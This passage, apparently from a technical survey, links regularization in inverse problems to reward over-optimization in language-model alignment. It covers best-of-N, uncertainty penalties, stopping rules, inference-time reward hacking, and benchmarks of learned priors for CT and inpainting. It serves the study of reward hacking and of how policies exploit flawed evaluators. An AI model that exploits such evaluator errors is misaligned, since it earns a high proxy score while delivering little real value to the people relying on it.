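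Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N because they measure success by how often an answer beats one from the reference policy, and the evaluator's error by how often it picks the wrong winner. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than a quantile rule. These measures rule out the examples behind the earlier result, in which a few rare answers have very different true scores. A win rate counts a disastrous answer as a single loss, the same as a slightly inferior one. Their conclusion therefore suits tasks where no answer can do exceptional harm or good.

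Best-of-N can still over-optimize the win rate if N is too large. Sriraman and Block avoid this by penalizing only the part of the density ratio above a cap M. With a strong enough penalty, the optimum is exactly a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, their method draws N answers and returns a random one from the best N/M, so with N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks at random from the top 100. Increasing N makes the estimate of the top tenth more precise but doesn't raise the cap. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer rule that chooses among the N answers at random, with better odds for higher-scoring ones. In its experiments, this rule reduced over-optimization when the reward model was weak.

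### Penalizing uncertain scores

The penalties so far treat all outputs with the same density ratio alike, even if the evaluator's scores are much more certain for some than for others. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates the problem with two actions, one of which has a slightly higher but much more uncertain estimated score. A method that maximizes the estimated score chooses that action.

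Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible scores for each answer. An imaginary adversary may change this distribution to make the average score as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst case has a closed form:

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average runs over the possible scores. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, it equals μ − v/(2β), so the deduction for uncertainty increases as β falls. The formula contains several rules that developers had used with an ensemble, a group of separately trained evaluators. A very large β gives the ensemble's average, and a very small β gives its lowest score. Subtracting a multiple of the variance corresponds to the Gaussian case.

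Suppose eight of ten evaluators score an answer 1 and the other two score it 0. The average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.70 and the Gaussian version gives 0.72. With β = 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.08, close to the lowest score, while the Gaussian version gives −0.8, lower than any evaluator's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the distribution's shape. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five evaluators.

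The Bayesian reading of the KL-penalized objective leads to the opposite rule. If exp(r/β) is the probability that an answer is optimal, averaging over the uncertainty gives +β·log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the average score. This value is 0.99 in the example with β = 0.05. An output with a very uncertain score gains from its small chance of being excellent, so the posterior formula alone does not justify caution about uncertain scores. A deduction for uncertainty has to come from the adversary. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both purposes only for simplicity.

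Any such deduction depends on how well the uncertainty tracks the actual error. An ordinary reward model outputs only one number per answer, with no uncertainty estimate. Evaluators in an ensemble often share training data and can have the same errors. When they do, their scores agree, so the variance is near zero even though a deduction is needed.

### A linear evaluator fitted to 100 labels

A small regression problem shows where the uncertainty comes from. Each design has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are uncorrelated and average zero in the training data. The first has variance 1 and the second only 0.01. The true score is r = x₁, so its coefficients are (1, 0). A developer fits a linear evaluator to 100 designs, with labels that contain noise of standard deviation 1. The standard errors of the coefficients are

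1/√(100 × 1) = 0.1 and 1/√(100 × 0.01) = 1

Suppose the fit gives (1, 1). The second coefficient is off by one standard error, which is not unusual. The evaluator also performs well on designs like the training data, where its error x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

Now the developer searches for a better design and uses a plain Tikhonov penalty to keep it near the average. Maximizing x₁ + x₂ − α(x₁² + x₂²) gives

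x = (1, 1)/(2α)

The search moves equally far along both features, although only the first has any value, so half of the rise in the proxy score is exploitation. A stronger penalty shortens the move but doesn't change its direction, so no choice of α corrects the error.

If the penalty instead weights each direction by the inverse of the data covariance, it becomes α(x₁² + 100·x₂²), and the optimum is

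x = (1, 0.01)/(2α)

This is within one degree of the right direction, and 99% of the rise in the proxy score is real. The weighting works because it follows the evaluator's uncertainty. The standard error of a predicted score is √(x₁² + 100·x₂²)/10, which is 0.1 for the design (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). Subtracting a multiple of the squared standard error, as the Gaussian formula of Hahami and colleagues does, therefore gives the same direction.

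Penalties on the policy apply this weighting automatically if the training designs came from the reference policy. When that policy is Gaussian with variances 1 and 0.01, the KL-penalized optimum is the same Gaussian with its center moved to (1, 0.01)/β. A shift along the second feature adds a hundred times more to the KL divergence than an equal shift along the first, because the reference policy's variance is a hundred times smaller there. Liu and colleagues obtain a similar effect for scores that are weighted sums of known features. They first transform the features to be uncorrelated and equally large under the reference policy. A plain penalty on the transformed features is then a weighted penalty on the original ones. In their tests, this version lost some of its advantage when the true score depended on features outside the known set.

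Regularizing the fit also helps. Adding 10 times the squared coefficients to the regression's squared error shrinks the estimate from (1, 1) to about (0.91, 0.09). This is the singular-value filter from the section on Tikhonov regularization, with squared singular values of 100 and 1. A plain penalty in the search then gives a direction of about (1, 0.1). This kind of penalty works in the fit, though it fails in the search, because the fit contains the data, and the data determine which coefficient to shrink.

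Neural networks have no such simple covariance matrix. For best-of-N sampling, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a substitute based on random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, randomly initialized network on familiar inputs, and poor imitation indicates an unfamiliar input. The paper proves that this kind of caution improves on plain best-of-N for linear models and small two-layer networks, under idealized training. It presents this setting as a way to build intuition, not as a realistic model of language.

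The weighted penalty would be wrong if the second feature mattered. With true coefficients of (1, 1), the estimate would be exactly right, but the penalty would still hold the second feature to a hundredth of the first. The 100 labels can't distinguish this case from the original one with any confidence. Labeling another 100 designs in which the second feature also has variance 1 would reduce the standard error of its coefficient to about 0.1.

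## Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best penalty strength in the earlier examples always depended on something unknown, such as the true component of an image or the true score of a rare output, so in practice people have to choose it without that knowledge. For inverse problems, mathematicians have proved guarantees for several rules for choosing it, and the strongest guarantees require knowing the size of the noise.

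### Fitting the data only to the noise level

If the noise has norm δ, even the true solution misses the data by δ, so there is no reason to aim for a closer fit. Morozov's discrepancy principle, as *Regularization of Inverse Problems* states it, is to choose the largest α for which

‖Ax_α − y‖ ≤ τδ

where x_α is the reconstruction and τ is a safety factor above 1. An operator can try a decreasing list of values and stop at the first one that satisfies the inequality.

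In the earlier example, the singular values are 1 and 0.1 and the truth is (1, 1). An error of +0.2 or −0.2 in the second reading makes the data (1, 0.3) or (1, −0.1). With δ = 0.2 and τ = 1, the principle gives α ≈ 0.02 in the first case, and the reconstruction is (0.98, 1.01), which is nearly perfect. In the second case, the error reverses the sign of the second reading. The principle gives α ≈ 0.21, and the reconstruction is (0.82, −0.04). This is poor, but inversion without a penalty would be worse, giving (1, −1).

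For Tikhonov regularization, the discrepancy principle achieves the best possible convergence rate when the true solution satisfies the source condition with ν up to 1, without requiring knowledge of ν or ρ. However, its guaranteed rate is never better than √δ, whereas a choice based on ν and ρ can reach δ^(2/3). If the misfit never falls to τδ, the forward operator or the noise estimate must be wrong, because the true solution would satisfy the inequality if both were right.

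### Stopping an iteration early

The Landweber method has no explicit penalty. It starts from zero and repeatedly takes a step that reduces the misfit:

x_{k+1} = x_k + ωAᵀ(y − Ax_k)

where ω is the step size. For a pattern with singular value s, the result after k steps is

x_k = [1 − (1 − ωs²)^k] · y/s

so patterns with large singular values converge quickly and the others slowly. With ω = 1 and the data (1, 0.3), the first component is right after one step. The second moves slowly toward 0.3/0.1 = 3 and passes the truth, 1, on the way:

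| Steps | Second component | Its error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The error first falls and then rises, a pattern called semi-convergence, while the misfit falls throughout. The discrepancy principle can set the number of steps, and here it stops the iteration at step 41. If the second reading is −0.1 instead, every step makes the second component worse, and the principle stops the iteration after the first step, at (1, −0.01).

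### Rules that use no noise level

*Convergence of Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Convex Tikhonov Regularisation* points out that the noise level is usually unknown in practice, so several rules use only the data. The L-curve criterion plots the size of the reconstruction against its misfit on logarithmic scales, and the curve often looks like an L. Along one arm, lowering α improves the fit with little growth in the reconstruction, and along the other, the reconstruction grows while the fit barely improves. The rule chooses the corner, or more exactly the α that minimizes the product of size and misfit. The Hanke–Raus rule chooses the α that minimizes the misfit divided by √α. Cross-validation hides some of the readings, reconstructs from the rest, and chooses the α that best predicts the hidden ones. It can't test the part of the reconstruction in the null space, because that part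 affects no reading.

In 1985 Bakushinskii proved that no rule that chooses the penalty strength α from the data alone can work in the worst case. If such a rule made the reconstruction converge for every truth and for all noise of size at most δ as δ goes to zero, the inverse would have to be continuous, so the problem would not have the instability that makes regularization necessary.

For example, let the nth pattern have singular value 1/n, and suppose the only nonzero reading is 1/n, on the nth pattern. This could be a perfect measurement of an object of strength 1, or a measurement of an empty scene with noise of size 1/n. A rule that uses only the data must give the same answer in both cases. It can't be right for perfect data and also converge for the empty scene, because the first requires it to return an object of strength 1 for every n, and the second requires its answers to approach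 zero as n grows and the noise vanishes. An operator who knows the noise level δ can tell the two cases apart, because δ is zero in the first and 1/n in the second.

*Regularization of Inverse Problems* gives two reasons why these rules often work anyway. The theorem concerns problems with infinitely many unknowns, but any computation has finitely many. The worst case also requires noise that looks exactly like the measurement of some object. Many instruments blur or average, so their noise-free data are smooth, while real noise jumps irregularly from one reading to the next. If at least a fixed fraction of the noise could not come from any object, the Hanke–Raus rule converges. The two-pattern example violates this condition, because the object (1, 3) would produce the noisy data (1, 0.3) exactly. Both the Hanke–Raus rule and the L-curve product then select an α near zero, and the reconstruction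 reproduces all the noise.

The rule in effect treats the misfit it accepts, δ*, as an estimate of the true noise level, δ. Its error bound contains the factor 1 + δ/δ*, which is 11 when the accepted misfit is a tenth of the true noise level. *A new regularization method for linear exponentially ill-posed problems* (2019) notes that rules of this kind can still outperform sophisticated rules that use the noise level.

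### One proxy for two true scores

A similar argument applies to evaluators. Suppose all common outputs have a true score of 0.5 and the evaluator scores them correctly. It gives a score of 1 to one output that the reference policy produces once in a million draws, but that output's true score could be either 1 or 0. A developer who labels 10,000 samples from the reference policy has a 99% chance of never seeing the output, in which case the labels are the same whichever true score it has.

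Any rule that uses only the proxy score, the reference policy and these labels must lead to the same policy in both worlds. If that policy produces the rare output with probability p, it falls short of the best policy by 0.5(1 − p) in the first world and by 0.5p in the second. These shortfalls add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues, ¼·ε·√C, is also 0.25 when the average error ε is 0.001 and the coverage C is 1,000,000.

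This is a direct construction, not a published extension of Bakushinskii's theorem, and the remedy is different. Knowing the noise level resolves his two cases, but knowing the evaluator's root-mean-square error doesn't resolve the two worlds here, because that error is at most 0.001 in both. The developer needs a label for the rare output or a bound on the worst-case error.

### How much information a safe objective requires

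Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026) ask how much information a proxy must convey about the true score to be safe for a very capable agent. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy score. They measure this information in bits, and a proxy built from a k-bit message about the true score conveys at most k bits.

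They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true score of a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true score. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and does no further harm. The primordial value, V̄, is what a capable agent achieves by optimizing a score unrelated to the true one. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be much lower than V₀, because such an agent would competently rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the baselines. To reach the threshold, the proxy must convey at least

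(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits, where D(a‖b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true score when the agent optimizes an unrelated one. The number p describes how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over environments. Then p is the largest of these averages.

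The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes so that the agent can probably reach one of them. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy must convey 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement for an agent that maintains a company's software is millions or billions of terabytes. That estimate depends on V̄ + σ̄/2 being much smaller. D grows only with the logarithm of 1/(V̄ + σ̄/2), so V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion) for D alone to reach a terabyte. Nobody has measured V̄ + σ̄/2 or p for a real system.

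The theorem also assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent. A second theorem allows known clusters of outcomes with equal scores, and p then refers to reaching a cluster. The bound would shrink to a few bits if the agent could reach one cluster in almost every environment, such as the cluster of all outcomes in which it leaves a power grid alone. Marklund and colleagues argue that clustering usually won't help, because they assume that similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments.

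The third theorem is more encouraging. For any positive amount of information, there are a proxy and a KL penalty strength with which the agent does better than V₀, as long as the best uninformed policies can differ in actual performance. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that strength.

### Stopping from a bound on the disagreement

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee for early stopping that uses one number besides the proxy itself. The paper treats a policy's occupancy measure as a point with one coordinate for each situation-action pair. The average score is then a linear function of position, so the proxy and the true score each have a fixed direction of steepest increase. The number the guarantee uses is θ, an upper bound on the angle between these two directions.

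If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true one. The true score therefore rises for certain if φ + θ is below 90°, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. Because cos φ is also the proxy gain per unit of distance as a fraction of its maximum g, the rule is to stop before the first step with

(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < g · sin θ

For θ = 30°, the search stops when the gain per unit of distance drops below half its maximum.

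The algorithm starts from a uniformly random policy and moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. When the frequency of some action reaches zero, the path must change direction, and the proxy then increases less per unit of distance. The algorithm takes as inputs the proxy, θ and the occupancy measures, and computing the occupancy measures requires a model of the environment or many simulated runs. The stopping point has the highest worst-case true score of any point on the path.

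Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. Without the rule, the true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With it, the true score never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Overestimating θ is safe but loses more reward, while underestimating it can remove the protection entirely.

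The same geometry works for density ratios if the reference policy weights the distances. The cosine of the angle is then the correlation ρ between the two scores, and g is the proxy's standard deviation. In the three-output example, ρ is 0.82 and g is 0.093, so the threshold is 0.053. The proxy score at first rises by 0.093 per unit of distance, but the rate drops to 0.014 once the mediocre output reaches zero probability. The rule stops optimization there, at the peak true score of 0.87. The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from their correlated-proxy theorem also has a coefficient of 0.053, and gives a true score of 0.86.

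Both methods depend on a good estimate of ρ. If a developer labels 100 samples from the reference policy, there is a 13% chance that none of them is the rare output. In that case, the developer sees only the two common outputs, on which the proxy and the true score are perfectly correlated, and estimates ρ as 1. The threshold and the penalty are then zero, and the search ends at the rare output, with a true score of 0.40.

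### Tuning on trusted labels

Instead of estimating a correlation, a developer can use trusted labels to estimate the true score at each optimization strength. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. Its input is a sample of outputs from the reference policy, each with a proxy score and a true score. The algorithm replaces the proxy scores with ranks u between 0 and 1. Since best-of-N sampling chooses an output of rank u with density N·u^(N−1), one labeled sample gives an estimate of the average true score for every N. HedgeTune finds the N at which the estimate stops rising, by solving

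∫ r(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

where r(u) is the average true score at rank u. For the softer, randomized version of best-of-N mentioned earlier, the condition is that the true score and the proxy rank have zero covariance among the selected outputs.

Khalaf and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that the average true score has at most one turning point as N grows, for any bounded true score. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the true score is 1 for ranks below 0.5, 0 from 0.5 to 0.99, 1 from 0.99 to 0.9999, and 0 above that. The average true score is then 0.51 for N = 1, 0.08 for N = 5, 0.94 for N = 500 and 0.01 for N = 50,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion holds for best-of-N if r(u) rises to a single peak and then falls. Otherwise, a developer should examine the whole curve, because the equation may have several solutions.

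In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true score except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. With the top 5% reversed, the tuned soft rule achieved a true score about 10% higher than best-of-N, starting at around N = 50. In the second experiment, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which served as the true score. Tuning found the peak in the true score when over-optimization occurred, but when the proxy always conflicted with the true score, the best choice was not to optimize at all.

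The second experiment had true scores for all 12,600 answers to each prompt, so it doesn't show how few labels are enough. Strong optimization needs many labels, because best-of-N mostly selects answers ranked in about the top 1/N. With 200 labels and N = 1,000, that range contains 0.2 labeled answers on average.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tune several weights at once. Their sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP) gives an output a probability proportional to

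exp(ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + …)

where s₁ is the output's log-probability under the reference model and the other s's are scores from reward models or further language models. The KL-penalized optimum is the special case with ω₁ = 1 and a single reward model, whose weight is 1/β. To set the weights, the algorithm draws candidate answers to a few calibration questions, checks each candidate against a trusted answer, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise the average trusted score. An optional penalty on the squared weights keeps them from growing without limit.

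The first test used multiple-choice science questions with images, 200 for calibration and 4,041 for evaluation. The evaluator was artificial, so its accuracy could be set. As its accuracy fell, the tuned policy relied more on the reference model. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of random guessing, the evaluator's weight became negative, because its preference for an answer was then evidence against that answer. A method that allows only positive weights would ignore such an evaluator.

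The second test used GSM8K, with 200 problems for calibration and 1,119 for evaluation. Four small language models scored the candidates, and each was used in turn as the reference model that generated them. The table gives the accuracy averaged over 20 to 200 candidates. The tuned method picks the candidate with the highest weighted score.

| Reference model | Single sample | Top best-of-N baseline | Tuned weights |
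|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Tuning helped most when the reference model was weak and a stronger model could judge its answers. These tasks have answer keys, so one trusted answer is enough to check any number of candidates. For a quality such as helpfulness, each candidate would need its own judgment.

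### Error that changes as the policy moves

The discrepancy principle relies on the error being fixed before the search begins, which is true of the measurement noise in a scan but not of evaluator error. In the Landweber example, the second reading was off by 0.2 at both step 1 and step 1,000, so a single value of δ was right for the whole search.

An evaluator's typical error depends on which outputs the policy produces. For the evaluator that overrates one output in a million, the root-mean-square error rises from 0.001 under the reference policy to 0.32 under a policy that produces this output 10% of the time. A stopping rule based on the initial figure would be badly wrong. Evaluator error resembles error in the forward operator more than it resembles noise, because operator error can also grow as the solution moves away from the reference.

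The same change makes the error easier to find. A developer who labels 100 samples from the reference policy has a 0.01% chance of seeing the overrated output, compared with 99.997% for 100 samples from the optimized policy. It therefore makes sense to optimize in stages, label fresh outputs after each one, and return to the previous policy if the true score has fallen. This works less well for rare disasters. If the new policy causes a disaster once in every 10,000 outputs, a sample of 100 will contain none 99% of the time.

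Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the proxy while the agent learns, for example by letting the agent ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. Their lower bound doesn't apply here, because they derive it for a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment.

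## Benchmarks of reconstruction with a wrong prior or a wrong model

A wrong prior or forward operator is hard to detect in practice, but researchers can introduce one deliberately and compare the reconstructions with a known truth. Several experiments from 2026 do this and measure how much of the resulting error good data can correct.

### How much the data leave open

Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, classify linear inverse problems by how many plausible images fit the data. If M is the set of plausible images and δ is the allowed misfit, the set of possible solutions is

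S = {x in M : ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ δ}

and its diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members. Iagaru and colleagues used such a diameter to limit the size of false details. Denker and colleagues use it as a measure of difficulty, and distinguish three types of problem:

| Type | Null space | Diameter of S | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-conditioned | None | Small once the noise is small | Deblurring with a known blur; low-dose CT from all angles |
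| Identifiable | Present, but plausible images hardly ever differ only within it | Small once the noise is small | CT from a few evenly spaced angles; a photograph with random pixels missing |
| Non-identifiable | Contains differences between plausible images | Large even without noise | A photograph with a large square missing; CT from a narrow range of angles |

The type of problem depends on M, which is an assumption. If a hospital counts only healthy brains as plausible, S may contain only nearly identical images, and the problem looks identifiable. If M also includes tumors that the scanner can't detect, S contains images with and without a tumor, and the problem is non-identifiable for the same scan.

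### Walnut scans with the right prior

For their main benchmark, Denker and colleagues used CT scans of 42 walnuts, 41 for training and one for testing. They simulated readings from 16, 32, 64 or 128 evenly spaced angles and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. The simplest serious competitor was total variation, which needs no training. Two other methods minimize the misfit plus a learned penalty. One penalty, the weakly convex ridge regularizer (WCRR), has 10,000 parameters. The other, the least-squares residual (LSR), has 4 million and penalizes the difference between an image and its denoised version.

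The generative priors have about 80 million parameters. DPS, RED-diff and DiffPIR each combine a diffusion model with the data in a different way. PnP-flow uses a closely related type of model in a plug-and-play solver.

The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels (dB). For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 times the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so a gain of 3 dB halves the squared error and a gain of 10 dB divides it by ten.

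| Method | 16 angles, noise 0.01 | 128 angles, noise 0.005 | 128 angles, noise 0.001 | 128 angles, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 23.2 | 31.3 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| WCRR | 25.0 | 33.8 | 40.6 | 45.5 |
| LSR | 29.6 | 36.0 | 41.9 | 45.8 |
| PnP-flow | 27.6 | 36.2 | 42.3 | 45.4 |
| DiffPIR | 27.7 | 34.1 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| RED-diff | 27.1 | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
| DPS | 22.8 | 27.2 | 27.3 | 27.1 |

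With 16 angles, LSR was about 2 dB better than any generative prior. The lead shrank to 0.6 dB with 32 angles, where LSR scored 31.9 dB and PnP-flow 31.2 dB. With 128 angles and the original noise level of 0.01, PnP-flow scored 33.1 dB, total variation 28.5 dB and DPS 27.6 dB. Denker and colleagues tuned every method on validation images with known ground truth, so an operator without such images should expect somewhat lower scores.

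The three right-hand columns test whether each method converges as the noise vanishes. Total variation, the learned penalties and PnP-flow do. DPS stays at 27 dB, and at a noise level of 0.001 its squared misfit is 131 times what the noise would explain. DiffPIR uses the same kind of diffusion model and scores 14 dB higher, a 25-fold reduction in squared error, so the diffusion model isn't the cause. Denker and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method handles the data. DPS and RED-diff take plain gradient steps toward a better fit, while DiffPIR solves a small least-squares problem at each step. PnP-flow also does this in the version tested, which Denker and colleagues modified because the original became unstable at low noise.

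### Training on organs, ellipses or faces

Denker and colleagues then retrained the priors on the wrong images: CT scans of human organs, synthetic images of ellipses, and photographs of celebrities' faces. They used these priors to reconstruct the same walnut from 128 angles. Total variation scores 28.5 dB on this task, and its score doesn't depend on the training data.

| Method | Organs | Ellipses | Faces |
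|---|---|---|---|
| WCRR | 29.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| LSR | 29.5 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| DiffPIR | 24.9 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| RED-diff | 25.1 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| PnP-flow | 25.5 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| DPS | 21.6 | 25.5 | 24.6 |

Only WCRR, with its 10,000 parameters, beat total variation every time, by 0.5 to 1.2 dB. It was robust, but with the right training images and 32 angles it scored 2.8 dB less than LSR. Stable Diffusion 3.0, a far larger, general text-to-image model, didn't help. It scored 27.8 dB with a prompt asking for a CT image of a walnut.

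Denker and colleagues suggest that large models reproduce their training distribution too closely. Size is probably part of the explanation, but the methods also differ in design and training, and the scores don't strictly follow size. When both were trained on ellipses, DiffPIR did better than the much smaller LSR. The variety of the training images also matters. LSR and all the diffusion methods did better when trained on faces than on organs, even though the organ images came from CT scanners.

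The misfit did not indicate that the prior was wrong. When Denker and colleagues trained PnP-flow on organs instead of walnuts, its reconstruction quality fell from 33.1 to 25.5 dB, an almost sixfold increase in squared error. In both cases, the squared misfit was 0.93 times the value expected from noise, so both images would have passed the discrepancy principle.

Penalty strength also determines how visible the wrong prior is in the reconstruction. When Denker and colleagues made the penalty strong enough, every generative prior trained on ellipses except DiffPIR made the walnut look like ellipses.

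### Wrong angles and a wrong noise model

An appendix to the benchmark tests errors in the model of the instrument. Denker and colleagues shifted each projection angle by a random amount of up to 0.7 degrees without telling the solver. In a separate test, they made the noise stronger where the signal was stronger, while the solver still assumed equal noise everywhere. They trained the priors on walnuts and kept the earlier settings. With 32 angles, the scores were:

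| Method | Correct model | Wrong angles | Wrong noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCRR | 29.1 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| LSR | 31.9 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| DiffPIR | 30.9 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| PnP-flow | 31.2 | 29.0 | 29.8 |

PnP-flow overtook LSR in both tests. Denker and colleagues conclude that generative priors cope better with modeling errors because they encode in detail what a walnut looks like, whereas the learned penalties mainly favor general properties such as smoothness and sharp edges. The noise test supports this, since both generative priors in the table lost less than both learned penalties. The angle test is less clear, because WCRR lost 2.1 dB, slightly less than PnP-flow. The advantage also depends on having the right training images. The benchmark did not combine a wrong operator with a wrong prior, although both are likely when a laboratory examines something new.

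### Blur and invention

When the data don't determine some region of the image, the learned penalties tend to blur it, and the generative priors tend to fill it with realistic detail. With 8 or 16 angles, the generative priors produced sharp structures inside the walnut that weren't there. In another test, Denker and colleagues removed part of a cat's face from a photograph and reconstructed it using priors trained on human faces. DiffPIR filled the gap with a human face, while WCRR and LSR left a smooth patch.

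Blur also gives a lower squared error. Suppose a missing pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Gray, at 0.5, always has a squared error of 0.25. A realistic guess of 0 or 1 is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5, which is 3 dB worse. The guess does better on measures of realism. One of these, LPIPS, is itself a learned evaluator, because it compares images by features that a trained network computes. With 32 angles, DiffPIR's images were twice as close to the truth as LSR's by LPIPS, although their squared error was about 25% higher.

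Denker and colleagues consider blur the safer failure in science and medicine, because a reader can see that something is missing, whereas a convincing false structure may lead to a wrong diagnosis. This argument assumes that the blur is visible. The total variation calculations showed that a penalty can also erase a small faint spot and leave what looks like healthy tissue. In photo editing, however, the goal is to invent realistic content, and Denker and colleagues find the learned penalties inadequate for that.

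### When a weak prior is good enough

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about wrong priors in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*. They reconstructed faces with a diffusion model trained on bedrooms, and cut the model's usual 1,000 steps to three, so that on its own it produced only crude images. Like Bora and colleagues, they kept the generator fixed and adjusted its input until the output fitted the data. To avoid fitting the noise, they withheld some of the data and used it to decide when to stop.

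With 70% of the pixels missing at random, the bedroom model reconstructed faces at 32.8 dB. A three-step model trained on faces reached 33.8 dB, and DPS with a full face model reached 32.0 dB. Unlike Bora and colleagues' generators, this kind of diffusion model takes an input with as many values as the image, which probably explains why a bedroom model can produce a face.

Jia and colleagues explain the result partly with a theorem. They represent the prior as a mixture of K narrow Gaussians, each centered on a candidate image, and treat a wrong prior as one with the wrong weights. Suppose no weight is more than C times another, there are m readings, and the best-fitting candidate beats every other by at least g per reading in noise-scaled misfit. The posterior probability of all the other candidates together is then at most

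C · K · exp(−g·m)

With a million candidates, C = 1,000 and g = 0.01, this bound is negligibly small for the inpainting test, which has about 59,000 readings. It would still be negligibly small if C were e⁵⁰⁰. If the data are instead a 16 × 16 color thumbnail with 768 values, the bound is far above 1 and guarantees nothing.

The theorem requires the true image, or something very close to it, to be among the candidates, so it doesn't cover a prior that excludes the truth. Jia and colleagues checked the gap g by comparing whole photographs with one another, which shows that the readings can distinguish one face from another. Small details are harder to confirm, because a detail of nine pixels has a 4% chance of falling entirely on missing pixels, where there are no readings to check it against.

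The other part of the explanation is that the bedroom and face models produce images with similar local structure. Jia and colleagues measured how quickly the similarity between pixels falls with distance, and the curves for the three-step bedroom model and a 20-step face model had a correlation of 0.9987. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since any two smoothly falling curves are highly correlated. A comparison with an untrained network is more convincing, because a method that used one reconstructed the faces at 29.1 dB, so training on bedrooms improved the result by almost 4 dB.

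Weak priors failed where the theorem gives no guarantee. In photographs of churches, Jia and colleagues removed a square with sides 0.6 times those of the image. DPS with a full church model scored 17.7 dB, the three-step church model scored 17.3 dB, and the three-step face model scored 15.4 dB and put something face-like in the hole. In the face test, the gap between a matched and a mismatched three-step prior also grew with noise, from 1.2 dB at a noise level of 0.01 to 3.6 dB at a level of 1.

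Missing data alone can't explain why the walnut results were so much worse, because 128 angles constrain the image quite well. Several other differences help to explain them:

- **Noise.** Both studies used a noise level of 0.01, but inpainting observes the remaining pixels directly, while CT has to undo a blurring operator that amplifies the noise. Removing the noise raised the total-variation score for the walnut by 14 dB.
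- **Type of image.** Photographs of faces and bedrooms share more local structure than walnuts and organs do. When Denker and colleagues moved from faces to cats in random inpainting, PnP-flow lost 4.4 dB and WCRR 3.8. With organs instead of walnuts as training data and 32 angles, PnP-flow lost 8.9 dB and WCRR 0.8. Jia and colleagues also found larger losses in science, where a mismatched prior cost between 4 and 8 dB in black-hole imaging.
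- **Baseline.** Jia and colleagues mainly compared weak priors with DPS, which did worse than total variation on the walnut even with the right training images. They don't claim that weak priors are generally better than strong ones, and they didn't test total variation.

Denker and colleagues also tested a version of LSR trained on ordinary photographs. Without noise, it scored 44.6 dB on the walnut, only 1.2 dB less than the version trained on walnuts. They tested only walnut-trained generative priors at lower noise levels. Repeating that test with organ-trained generative priors would show whether less noisy data can eventually correct them too, as the theorem suggests.

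### Testing for a suspected error in the prior

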